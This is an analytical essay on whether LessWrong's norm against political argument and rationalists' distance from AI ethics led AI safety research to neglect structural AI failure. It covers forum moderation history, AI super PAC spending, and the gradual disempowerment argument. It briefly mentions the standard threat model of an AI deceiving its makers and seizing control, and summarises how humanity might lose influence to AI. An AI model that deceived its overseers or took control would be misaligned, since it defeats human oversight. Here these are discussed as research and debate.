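# Rationalist norms against political argument, distance from AI ethics, and the neglect of structural AI failure

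## The claim and the communities it concerns

The rationalist community is a network of writers and readers, centred on the web forum LessWrong, who want to reason better and took an early interest in the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This network produced much of the first work on AI safety, which is research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Rationalists discouraged political argument on their main forum and kept their distance from AI ethics, the academic field that studies the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems. Some critics, including people inside the community, think these habits made AI safety researchers slow to study how markets, governments and other institutions could fail as AI spreads, even if every AI system behaves as intended.

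### The communities

LessWrong began as an offshoot. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had helped to set up a research institute in 2000 (the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and from 2006 he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson on a group blog called Overcoming Bias. He took his essays to the new forum in February 2009. Rationalists call those essays the Sequences, and one of them, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", gave the community its stock phrase for why politics makes a bad topic. In 2013 Scott Alexander, one of the forum's most popular writers, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and a good part of the community's attention went with him. Developers rebuilt LessWrong in 2018 and opened the AI Alignment Forum beside it for technical work. ("Alignment", for an AI system, means getting it to pursue what people want.)

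Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It took its name in 2011 and overlaps with the rationalist community. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists said they had first heard of EA through LessWrong; by 2020 the figure was 8.2%. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 (22%) called themselves effective altruists. EA donors have paid for much AI safety research, so their preferences could have shaped the field regardless of LessWrong's rules.

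AI ethics has roots in computing, law, philosophy and the social sciences. A typical question in the field is whether a program for sorting job applicants treats some groups worse than others, and who is responsible if it does. Many of its researchers take a sociotechnical view, studying a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. Some of its best-known figures are dismissive of the rationalists. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres group rationalism and EA with other movements under the critical label TESCREAL.

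None of these groups has a clear boundary, and many people belong to two of them. AI safety has also grown beyond the forum where much of it started. The claim that the rationalists neglected political economy can therefore only be about where most of their effort went, since it is easy to find individuals who did not neglect it.

### Three neglected subjects

Political economy is the study of how ownership, markets, law and political power shape one another. It covers, among other things, how AI companies and their owners use money in politics. In the 2026 American midterm elections, the industry's money went through two networks of super PACs, campaign committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The president of OpenAI and investors in the company funded one network, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, favours tighter regulation,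 and its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores of New York. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

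Such money bought less than its donors hoped, at least this time. By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the PACs had noticed how much the public disliked AI. After the vote, Stan reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost (*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

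Institutional erosion is harder to see, because the institution keeps its outward form while it loses the capacity to do its job. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution authority considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, which its staff expected to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Items on the board's agenda usually draw a handful of public comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 messages in opposition. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a 2026 Los Angeles Times report, the messages came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The authority's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the letters. The board rejected the rule by 7 votes to 5.

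Blaming the result on AI would be rash. Nobody outside the company knows how the campaign used it, there were only five replies, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rule in court, and real people turned up to object to the cost. But public comment is still vulnerable to AI. Officials can treat comments as a sign of public feeling only while each one takes someone a little effort, and software that writes the letters removes that effort.

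The example of market-driven AI failure is a crash in early 2018, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive braking system would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

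Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to argue for a third way of thinking about AI risk, alongside misuse and accident. Structural failure is harm that comes from incentives and institutions rather than from one malfunctioning system or malicious actor. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents look for a malicious person to stop or an engineer who could have been more careful. In a structural case, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, the level of risk would stay about the same even if one such person behaved differently. In their other example, AI makes it much easier to find an enemy's nuclear missiles and submarines. A government that fears for its own deterrent then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even though the AI works as intended and nobody has misused it.

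The Uber crash fits that definition less well than the nuclear case does, because somebody switched the brake off and could have left it on. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The Uber crash looks much like the Boeing case by that standard. It seems better to treat "structural" as a matter of degree, and to ask how much of the danger would have remained with a different engineer in the same job. A wide definition also leaves less neglect to explain, since it includes a good deal of older rationalist writing about races between AI developers.

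### The gradual disempowerment argument

The clearest case of the supposedly neglected kind of work appeared in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set aside the usual story in AI safety, in which a capable system deceives its makers and then seizes control, and argued that humanity could lose its influence with no seizure at all. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

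1. Economies, states and cultures today serve human wants tolerably well. (They do not claim that these systems are just, only that on the whole people get things they want from them.)
2. This is partly because people steer the systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Mostly, though, it is because the systems cannot run without people. In the United States consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, and a state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them educated and willing.
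3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes the need for people. Competition forces the pace: a company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and so does a country. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will also be better at collecting the reward.
4. Loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on politics and public opinion, and win rules that make them richer. Repairs can backfire too. If the state taxes AI profits and hands the money out, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
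5. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters, and perhaps cannot secure food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because they see no obvious way back from it.

The argument fits poorly with a research programme about making single systems obey, because the failure it describes could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. It also relies on social science, as step 2 shows. The best evidence there is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil revenue or similar income. Such governments need their citizens' taxes less, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The analogy is suggestive, but even a rentier state needs human soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government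 did not need its people at all.

The last step is the one to worry about. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners would seem to keep their power, and the likely outcome is rule by a small group of rich or well-armed people. That would be terrible, but it is different from the disempowerment of everybody, and the remedies might differ too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, leave out organised resistance, and use sociology and political science superficially. The midterm results slightly support him, since heavy spending by the industry ran into public hostility. However, Kulveit and colleagues do expect resistance. They argue that those who resist will lose out to those who do not, and that AI could make it harder for people to organise. One election cannot settle whether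 resistance would work.

The same six people soon published a version of the argument in a respected venue. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They list forerunners in philosophy, economics, sociology and AI research, so it is fair to ask why AI safety researchers had not made more of this material before.

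### Four links

Kulveit and colleagues write that misuse and abrupt takeover had motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. Six years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach. These are the impressions of well-placed people who were promoting an alternative, and neither group counted papers. Still, the two accounts agree, so it is reasonable to assume some neglect of structural failure and look for its cause.

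Andrew Critch (2021), in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, put a version of the charge to LessWrong's own readers. Critch, an AI safety researcher, had found them harder to interest in "multi/multi" problems, meaning those with many AI systems that answer to many different people, than AI researchers with no ties to the community. He concluded that rationalists and effective altruists had become systematically biased against thinking about power. In the discussion below the post he added that he was surer of the weakness than of any particular account of how it arose. That is a good reason to take the causal story apart. In full it runs:

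1. A norm against political argument existed in the rationalist community and had force.
2. The norm spread from partisan quarrels to the analysis of power and institutions.
3. Mistrust of AI ethics kept AI safety researchers from taking up structural work that already existed.
4. Without these habits, people in AI safety would have done more such work.

LessWrong's old posts and comments are public, so it is easy to check whether the norm existed. Showing how strong it was requires other evidence, such as moderators giving political posts less visibility or writers dropping a subject because of the rule. If people argued about politics freely on the site, or moved the argument to Slate Star Codex with no real drawback, the norm was too weak to explain much.

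It is less certain that the norm against political argument extends to power as a subject, since a person can obey a ban on party quarrels and still write about lobbying law. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made much the same point when he replied to Critch that rationalists avoid trying to shift the balance of power but think a great deal about conflict and how it could go wrong. Critch answered that people who fear manipulation first avoid political action and then, by extension, avoid thinking about politics at all. Nonpartisan posts about corporate power or weak governments that readers or moderators nonetheless treated as political would support Critch. A steady supply of well-received posts on arms races and broken institutions would count against him, as would evidence that people kept quiet about power for some other reason, such as strategy.

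The third link requires that structural work existed in a form AI safety researchers could use, that they knew of it or could easily have found it, and that they set it aside because of who wrote it. Showing that the two fields seldom cite each other is not enough, because most pairs of academic fields seldom do. Recorded dismissals would support the claim, as would ideas that AI safety researchers reinvented years after AI ethics researchers had published them. Evidence that AI safety researchers were just as slow to read political scientists and economists, with whom they had no quarrel, would weaken it. If Jedlička is right that even the 2025 argument uses social science thinly, training and habit may explain more than mistrust does. Relevant work may also have been scarce. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019 that social scientists outside economics had mostly been slow to pay attention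 to AI.

The last link concerns what would have happened without the two habits, so all the evidence for it has to come from comparison. One test is whether researchers who shared the rationalists' interest in advanced AI but had neither habit did more structural work. Another is timing. A rise in such work soon after the forum loosened its rules, or after relations with AI ethics improved, would support the claim, while a rise that followed the arrival of powerful commercial AI would suggest that people simply write about a problem once they can see it. Dafoe and Zwetsloot published their structural view in 2019, when both habits were still in place. Dafoe then directed a research centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to the same early circle of AI safety and EA as LessWrong. The habits therefore did not prevent this sort of work, though they may have made it rarer.

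The full story is true only if all four links hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the full story has about a 41% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But the forum norm and the mistrust of AI ethics are separate causes, and either could have done damage without the other. Even if the norm never spread beyond party quarrels, the mistrust might still have kept useful work out. Only the fourth link is necessary to every version of the story, and it has the least direct evidence.

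## How the rule against political argument worked

Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened, as advice to people who write about reasoning. He supposed that being on the wrong side of a political argument could get our distant ancestors killed, and that people today bring the instincts that evolved then to disputes about the minimum wage. Once people know which side they are on, they treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument for their side and attacking every argument against it, because anything else feels like treason. He thought this happened even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly in their own work.

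The advice Yudkowsky drew from this is quite narrow. His main example is a puzzle that AI researchers use to study how a program should reason when its general rules conflict. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky complained that this example distracts students and makes the Republicans among them feel unwelcome, when any two conflicting rules would have worked. He advised writers making a point about science or rationality to choose examples from outside current politics, and those making a point about politics to choose an old case, such as Louis XVI. Writers who really need a current case, such as attempts to ban evolution from schools, should discuss it without blaming the whole Republican Party, he said.

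Yudkowsky added that he was not telling anyone to be apolitical. He called politics an important domain for individuals to apply their rationality to, but a terrible one in which to learn or discuss rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational". Nobody running a public forum can be sure that everyone on it is rational, so readers could use the essay to justify keeping politics off a forum.

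Commenters disagreed about the lesson from the start. One accepted that people are more biased about politics than about most things, and concluded that politics should offer many examples to anyone who studies bias. Another replied that it offers many examples of bias in *other* people. He had learned to think critically at law school, by working on questions that rarely make anyone angry, such as the exceptions to the hearsay rule.

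### From advice to norm

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, wrote in *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a January 2021 post, that Yudkowsky's essay had made several distinct points, but people remembered the title and repeated it to their friends. Some of them, he wrote, took it to mean that politics is simply bad, and LessWrong ended up with "a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". Arnold did not know whether the norm had been good or bad. To remedy the misunderstanding, he reposted the essay under a title that contained its actual advice.

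In the discussion below, a commenter suggested that the short version also spread because it is polite. It is easier to tell a newcomer that politics kills everybody's mind than that he in particular is not up to the conversation. The commenter thought the drawback was that people stopped paying attention to who could discuss politics well.

Readers of the old LessWrong enforced the norm largely through comments and downvotes. The scores of posts that link back to *Politics is the Mind-Killer* give some idea of how harshly they treated political topics. "Let's talk about politics", posted in September 2012, ended on −25 points. "Any existential risk angles to the US presidential election?", posted the next day, ended on −16, although existential risk was one of the community's main concerns. But "Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity" reached 41 points that November, and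 a December post on how anyone could know whether gun control works got 17. A low score can also just mean a bad post. Readers seem to have punished some political posts and welcomed others, roughly as one would expect from a vague norm.

### How moderators sorted posts

In September 2017, with the new LessWrong in open beta, the team that rebuilt the site turned the habit into written guidelines for the frontpage, which asked users to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum. The team explained that such issues spread fast and crowd out other topics, and that feelings run too high for people to build skills or come to agree. They added that plenty of others already discuss the same questions and that a passing news story often starts the discussion. The team separately discouraged topics that would interest people for only a couple of weeks, such as a politician's recent actions.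 They admitted that nobody could say exactly what counts as a hot-button issue, and they didn't want users to agonise over it. Users could write what they liked on their personal blogs within the site.

By June 2019, when the LessWrong team wrote a new FAQ, the system worked like this:

1. A user could publish on practically any topic. Moderators removed spam and criminal material, and reserved the right to take down other posts in extreme cases, which they expected to be very rare.
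2. The moderation team decided whether the post belonged on the frontpage. It had to be relevant to the site's main interests and "timeless", meaning not about recent events, and the writer had to be trying to explain rather than persuade. Moderators generally kept divisive topics off.
3. A frontpage post appeared by default in the homepage's list of latest posts. It was also eligible for curation: moderators picked about three posts a week from the frontpage and emailed them to a list of subscribers, which had passed 30,000 by January 2025.
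4. Everything else remained a personal blogpost. Readers could find it by ticking a box on the homepage, opening the page of all posts, visiting the author's profile, or noticing a comment on it in the homepage's feed of recent discussion.
5. Moderators could close that last route as well, by taking comments on a controversial or political post out of the feed. They did not think newcomers should meet such arguments first.

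The team insisted that none of this was a judgment of quality. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator compared the frontpage to a physics journal, which would be worse if it also printed physicists' quarrels, however important those were. He had just taken a post about the rationalist community off the frontpage, and he suggested that the writer put the general model of how communities work on the frontpage and apply it to this community in a separate personal blogpost. Moderators recommended much the same approach to the culture war. They pointed to a frontpage essay on why some people judge a claim by itself while others also judge its associations, which helped readers understand many political arguments without joining in.

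A personal blogpost certainly lost readers, though how many is hard to tell. In the 2021 discussion under *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a moderator admitted that even many longstanding members did not realise there were posts outside the frontpage that they might want to see. One user learned from that comment that a button would show them. The moderator suggested possibly giving personal blogposts a 50-point penalty instead of hiding them, so that a post would still reach everyone once it had collected about 75 points. This would have let enthusiastic readers overrule the moderators, which they could not do under the existing system.

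### An election and a pandemic

The moderators went further in January 2020. In LessWrong's *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, a moderator warned that posts about that year's presidential election might disappear from the homepage, the recent discussion feed and the page of all posts. Readers would have to subscribe to a writer to be sure of seeing that writer's posts. The moderator used a comparison from an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, who likened election politics to a swarm of locusts that arrives every four years and eats everything. In this comparison, people can't defeat the swarm, but they can keep some fields clear until it leaves.

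Participants in the thread remembered the previous election differently. One thought there had basically been a ban on politics in 2016, because the site had no personal blogs to move it to at the time. Another did not recall a hard ban, had found some election discussion in the archives, and thought people had mostly followed an unwritten norm voluntarily. Two users said they had never seen a locust swarm on LessWrong. The norm may have prevented such swarms, or there may have been few potential participants to begin with.

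The moderators relaxed the rule during the pandemic. They encouraged posts on COVID-19 in March 2020, when useful information was scarce. By May they had largely stopped putting such posts on the frontpage, partly because readers complained that the site seemed unable to discuss anything else. In December they began featuring blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly updates there, but kept other news-driven COVID posts off. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced this as an explicit exception. Another moderator defended it, arguing that many readers had no good source of information and their health was at risk.

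These updates were political by any ordinary standard. Mowshowitz explicitly called for the World Health Organization to be destroyed and described New York's mayor as the second-worst person. The moderators persuaded him to tone down the most overt passages, but conceded that the posts clearly broke the guidelines. One user objected at length that moderators held everybody except a favoured writer to the standard of calm explanation. He accepted posts with political implications, and pointed out that AI safety is political too. He would have allowed political subjects and excluded opinion pieces on American politics, which is nearly the reverse of what happened.

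In this episode, LessWrong gave its most prominent place to furious criticism of public health agencies for months, which suggests that the site could tolerate criticism of institutions. But the criticism got that place only because there was an emergency and the author was trusted. A less well-known writer with an equally good case against another agency had no way to claim the same treatment.

### The post about "wokism"

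In late 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, a LessWrong user asked where the economic incentive for "wokism" came from. Disney, Hollywood and the universities normally care about money, the user wrote, so why were they leaning so hard in a progressive direction? Fear of public condemnation would explain some of it. But many customers dislike political lectures in entertainment they have paid for, and if ideology alone were driving these companies, competitors should have taken their business.

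Although "woke" is a loaded word, the question was a fair one about how law, labour and customers shape what companies do, and several people answered it that way. One thought that American anti-discrimination law makes employers prove their innocence when they fire someone, so companies buy training programmes as protection. Another said that progressives have money to spend and Disney wants it, and noted that the studio cuts a gay kiss from *Star Wars* for markets where it would be a problem. Others credited committed employees, or the free advertising that comes with a controversy. One suspected that companies like this kind of activism because it distracts from other kinds that would cost them more. Another commenter gave the sort of reply the norm existed to prevent, advising the questioner to avoid the word "woke" so as not to signal allegiance to "the Bad Guys".

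One moderator put the post on the frontpage. Arnold then moved it back to personal blog and explained why in public. He wrote that under the team's last published policy, highly divisive topics belonged on personal blogs, and that users who hovered over the frontpage option still saw a note to avoid political topics. But Habryka and another moderator, Ruby Bloom, had come to think that the test should be whether a post was timeless, and that a timeless post about politics could go on the frontpage. Habryka apparently felt that he had meant this all along and that the wording had been garbled on its way to the site. Arnold saw some appeal in this test, but he thought politics caused so much trouble in practice that it needed its own rule. He was in the minority, and argued that the team should at least announce a new rule before applying it.

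The questioner asked whether political topics were also unwelcome on personal blogs, and whether there was a respectful way to raise one. Arnold replied that personal blogs were fine. On the frontpage, he said, people concerned about timelessness would want to know why the question would still matter in ten years, after the media had moved on, while those concerned about political conflict would want the writer to do more to draw readers' attention away from the conflict. Arnold thought many of the replies were already making the discussion worse, as he would expect when newcomers see such a post on the frontpage.

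The choice of test made no difference in this case, since Habryka did not find the post timeless either. But the two tests could give different results for something like a general study of how companies capture their regulators. Habryka and Bloom would have accepted it as timeless, while a moderator applying the older wording could have excluded it as divisive. A writer in 2022 could not have known which moderator would review the post.

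### The EA Forum's version

The EA Forum, effective altruists' own discussion site, has a somewhat different rule. Its policy, written during an American presidential campaign, doesn't ban posts for being political, but it restricts some of them to the personal blog category. These include posts for or against a candidate, posts that neutrally ask what readers think of a candidate (since the answers will mostly be advocacy), and posts on policies with only a weak connection to effective altruism, such as a candidate's position on gun rights. Posts about policies directly connected to the movement's main causes can go on the frontpage, as can general systems for scoring candidates. The moderators' example of an acceptable policy post was about a campaign to increase Canada's development aid.

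The EA Forum also had a timelessness test, at least as a description of most frontpage posts, which its staff expected to stay relevant for five to ten years. A personal blogpost there loses visibility much as it does on LessWrong. The forum hides it from the frontpage list by default but still shows it in the recent discussion feed, on the page of all posts and on the author's profile.

During the 2024 campaign a user who was apparently unaware of the policy posted an argument that one presidential candidate was much better than the other on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people outside the United States. The post had 23 points after about an hour. Soon afterwards the moderators reclassified it as a personal blogpost, and its author said it then got less attention. Some commenters found the policy inconsistent, because bitter disputes about people within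 the movement had stayed on the frontpage and done more damage. One defender of the policy said that effective altruists would have to work with whoever won, and that being tied to one party would hurt them.

The EA Forum's wording was friendlier than LessWrong's to someone who wanted to write about AI regulation. The Forum's moderators first asked whether a policy mattered to the movement's aims, and AI policy mattered a great deal to many effective altruists. LessWrong's 2017 guidelines made no exception for relevance. If an AI bill became a hot-button issue, users were supposed to keep discussion of it to a minimum, however much the bill mattered to the future of AI.

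### What Habryka said later

Some people on LessWrong deny that there was ever a norm against politics, and Yudkowsky's essay on its own gives them a decent case. Habryka disagreed in a comment from about January 2026. He wrote that LessWrong had discouraged content on American politics for many years, including under his own management. The team had stopped doing so around four or five years earlier, he said, because politics had become more relevant to what many people on the site were trying to do. They still kept political content off the frontpage unless the writer tried hard to be timeless and non-partisan.

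That puts the change in 2021 or shortly after. This fits the wokism case, where most of the moderators already favoured the looser test at the end of 2022 but the site's written instructions did not yet reflect this. Users took even longer to learn of the change. After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, one user was surprised to find a political discussion on LessWrong and asked whether politics was banned. Another answered that cheering for Republicans or Democrats was still taboo, but that a blanket ban on anything connected with politics "hasn't been true for years". He said AI had become a political subject and campaigns for AI laws were acceptable. A third person told the first that politics was discouraged but not banned.

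Habryka made his statement in an argument about his own conduct. Because he runs LessWrong, a user wanted him to comment in a way that didn't reveal which party he preferred. The user worried that otherwise a few supporters of the other party would leave, the rest would feel freer to attack it, and the site would gradually descend into partisan noise. Habryka agreed that this was a danger, but he thought it would be bad conduct for people to systematically hide their political opinions, because those opinions matter. Someone else observed that this change of position was a little tricky to make after nearly two decades of telling people that politics is the mind-killer.

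The visibility rule has remained in place since the change. In September 2026 the LessWrong page of "political prerequisites" still told users to read a set of essays before discussing politics, and to be extra careful and charitable. It said that moderators do not promote news-driven posts to the frontpage, so mostly longtime readers see them. It also said that newcomers who had come to weigh in on a current political fight should write about other things first.

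### The case for the norm

The moderators had sensible reasons for this, and LessWrong's election notice gives three of them. One is that political examples make an abstract point harder to discuss. If a writer uses a real dispute to show that parties often divide over facts more than over morals, readers will argue about which party is right, but they can focus on the pattern if the example is a made-up quarrel over whether vanilla causes cancer. One commenter called this a bad compromise, because an abstraction drawn from politics will either bring in the politics or be dull.

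The other two reasons concern who joins and who leaves. When people who care mostly about rationality and a little about politics discuss politics with each other, they attract people who care more about it, who attract others in turn. Meanwhile, members who find politics tedious or fear for their reputations go elsewhere. On this account, one extra political post does almost no harm, but many together do, so it makes sense to limit how many people see such posts and leave the posts themselves alone. The moderators did not oppose political discussion as such. One of them wrote in the same thread that longtime members could have good and productive political discussions if few others were watching.

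The reason most relevant to AI is a wish to keep AI risk free of party labels. When another user proposed relaxing the norm in 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said he wanted to be able to talk about AI safety on LessWrong "without being implicitly associated with lots of other political content". He argued that readers would make the association whether or not it was fair, so politics was better discussed offline. A third user said they had stopped mentioning LessWrong in real life because of the political baggage it had picked up years before.

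The user who wanted to relax the norm conceded that guilt by association was a real problem and did not claim to have solved it. But this user replied that existential risk is itself political and that the movement, as it grew, was bound to conflict with other people's politics, and asked how that would go if its members had never learned how politics works. Hubinger did not think that discussing politics only in person would slow anyone down, because he thought persuasive political argument online was nearly always bad. He admitted that AI safety research would suffer a good deal if people could only do it face to face. That concession weakens his position if the politics of AI is also a research subject. Another participant challenged the distinction between political and non-political topics. He wrote that astronomy was political in Rome in 1632, though not in Berkeley in 2019, and that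 a community unable to think clearly about whatever was political in its own time would have got the solar system wrong.

An old objection posted under *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is that anyone can use the phrase against any political argument, and that people who benefit from present arrangements gain the most when others use it. The essay's defenders have never fully answered this objection. It is correct, and it is a reason to prefer a rule about visibility to a slogan, because a moderator can move a post to personal blog without telling anybody that its argument is wrong.

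### Does politics make people reason worse?

All these arguments assume that politics spoils people's reasoning. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested something close to this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They measured how good 1,111 American adults were with numbers, then gave them a small table of results to interpret. For some of them, the table was about a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients did better without the cream, since 84% of non-users improved, compared with 75% of users. But the cream can seem to work because 223 is by far the largest number in the table.

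Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. The experimenters swapped the column headings for half the people on each topic, so that the data showed the cream or the ban helping in one version and making things worse in the other.

When the data were about the skin cream, people who were good with numbers found the right answer more often. When the data were about the handgun ban, participants did better if the right answer suited their politics, which meant that the ban had reduced crime for liberals and increased it for conservatives. The gap was larger among the more numerate, who were about 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with about 25 points for the less numerate. This suggests that clever people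 on a forum can't count on their cleverness to protect them from political bias.

Later experiments have supported the claim that politics biases how people read data better than the claim that numerate people are more biased. In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,015 Swedish adults a similar table about refugees and crime. Nationally minded participants were 18 points more likely than globally minded ones to read the figures correctly when they linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when they linked refugees to less. But the more numerate participants were less biased. The title of Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) states their finding: *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

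So Yudkowsky seems to have been right that people handle the same evidence differently once it touches their politics, and there is no solid reason to think that clever people do this more than others. These studies didn't test his evolutionary explanation. Loyalty to a side may also not be the whole cause. Someone with good grounds for thinking that gun bans reduce crime might reasonably double-check a table that suggests the opposite, but accept one that supports their view without checking it. This would produce much the same pattern of errors as loyalty would.

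These experiments also provide only weak support for a forum rule. The participants worked alone, so the results don't show whether discussion corrects such mistakes or makes them worse. The topics were guns and refugees, on which people had already taken sides. Few people in 2015 had taken sides on how an AI company should be governed, so the experiments gave no reason to expect similar mistakes on that subject until political parties took positions on it.

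### What the rule covered and what it left free

The rule most restricted election news and arguments for or against a party or candidate, followed by writing about any current events, and then subjects on which readers already had sides. A post on the super PACs that spent millions for and against Alex Bores would have stayed on a personal blog under every version of the LessWrong rule, and the EA Forum's moderators would also have kept it off their frontpage if it took a side on him. Posts about the flood of messages to the air pollution board in California are harder to classify. A report on the board's vote is news, but a general argument about AI and public comment would pass the timelessness test.

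The rule mostly did not restrict general theory. Examples include an account of how governments that live on oil revenue come to need their citizens less, and a model of companies that drop human oversight because their competitors have. Both are relevant to AI, not tied to the news, and try to explain something. Under the written criteria of 2019, either could have gone on the frontpage, as long as the moderator on duty did not find it divisive. The rule also did not apply to papers, or to anything that people in AI safety wrote on their own websites.

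Writers on political economy do lose something under such a rule, because people learn much of what they know about lobbying and captured regulators by following particular companies and bills while the outcome is still open. LessWrong allowed that kind of work, but few people would see it, so a writer who wanted readers had a reason to take out the names and dates. If Critch is right that the norm also weakened people's thinking about power, it did so through habit, since the written rules were much narrower.

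## Whether the norm spread to power as a subject

LessWrong's written rules allowed users to publish general work on lobbying, weak regulators or the ownership of AI companies. If the norm against political argument stopped them, it must have done so by limiting what they felt able to think about, and most of the evidence for that is testimony. The most detailed testimony is in Critch's 2021 post, *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*. Critch gave each part of the post an "epistemic status", a rationalist custom of stating how well supported a claim is. His labels range from publicly verifiable fact to speculation, and most of the passages on the politics norm are near the speculative end.

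Critch wrote the post in response to private conversations. More than one LessWrong reader had told Critch that problems involving many AI systems and many owners couldn't matter much, because a community that reasoned so carefully gave them little attention. Some had added that the AI researchers who did care about these problems must be reasoning badly. Critch thought it more likely that the community was biased.

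### Critch's causes

The best supported of the causes Critch gives is deliberate silence about competition, which he bases on facts he calls "somewhat-publicly verifiable". For a time, he wrote, influential rationalists avoided discussing how rivals would compete to build and use AI, and he sometimes did the same. They feared that if they talked about whose values a powerful AI would serve, companies and governments would start to fight over it. The fear was reasonable when the Singularity Institute produced a significant share of all public discussion of advanced AI. Critch quotes a message in which Yudkowsky recalls defending a fragile sense of common purpose every time somebody asked "Friendly to who?" ("Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with good goals.) Yudkowsky holds Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, partly responsible for destroying that sense of common purpose. By 2021, Critch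 thought the silence was no longer useful, because competition had already arrived and being tactful on LessWrong would not persuade OpenAI and DeepMind to merge.

Keeping quiet about power to avoid giving people a motive to fight over AI is a strategy, and it owes little to the politics norm. People who do this have thought about power and decided that it is dangerous to discuss. One commenter pointed to a 2004 paper, written three years before *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, in which Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a powerful AI and wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over its initial design. Newer members might still have copied the silence without learning the reason for it. Another commenter, however, wrote that it was already obvious in 1995 that competition would shape the outcome, so trying to ignore it was not an innocent mistake.

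Critch draws his next cause from personal experience, which he says many readers probably share. As a graduate student, around 2010 to 2013, he would tell other students that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. He found that these questions nearly always led the conversation away from extinction, and never towards a way for many parties to agree on safety, so he built up a resistance to people who asked them. By 2015 he had come to believe that conflicts among many parties were part of the extinction problem. When he told colleagues this, their reaction felt like his own earlier "immune" response. The students had been asking roughly what an AI ethics researcher would ask, so this reflex has at least as much to do with distance from AI ethics as with a rule about politics.

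Critch links the norm against political argument to self-doubt, and he marks this link as observation and speculation. He concedes that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't tell anyone to stop thinking about politics. But the essay opens by saying that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics, and readers who doubt their own immunity might decide to avoid the subject. They would then get no practice, which would give them more reason to doubt themselves.

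To show the essay's reach, Critch counted 32 posts that cite it and have at least 32 points each. He called this its "LessWrong h-index", after a measure of academics' influence (a researcher with an h-index of 32 has 32 papers with at least 32 citations each). The count shows that the essay was well known among people who wrote popular posts, but not what they took from it. Highly rated posts that link to it include "Abnormal Cryonics" and "Dunbar's Function", whose titles suggest little about politics, and "Politics is hard mode", which offers a less forbidding slogan.

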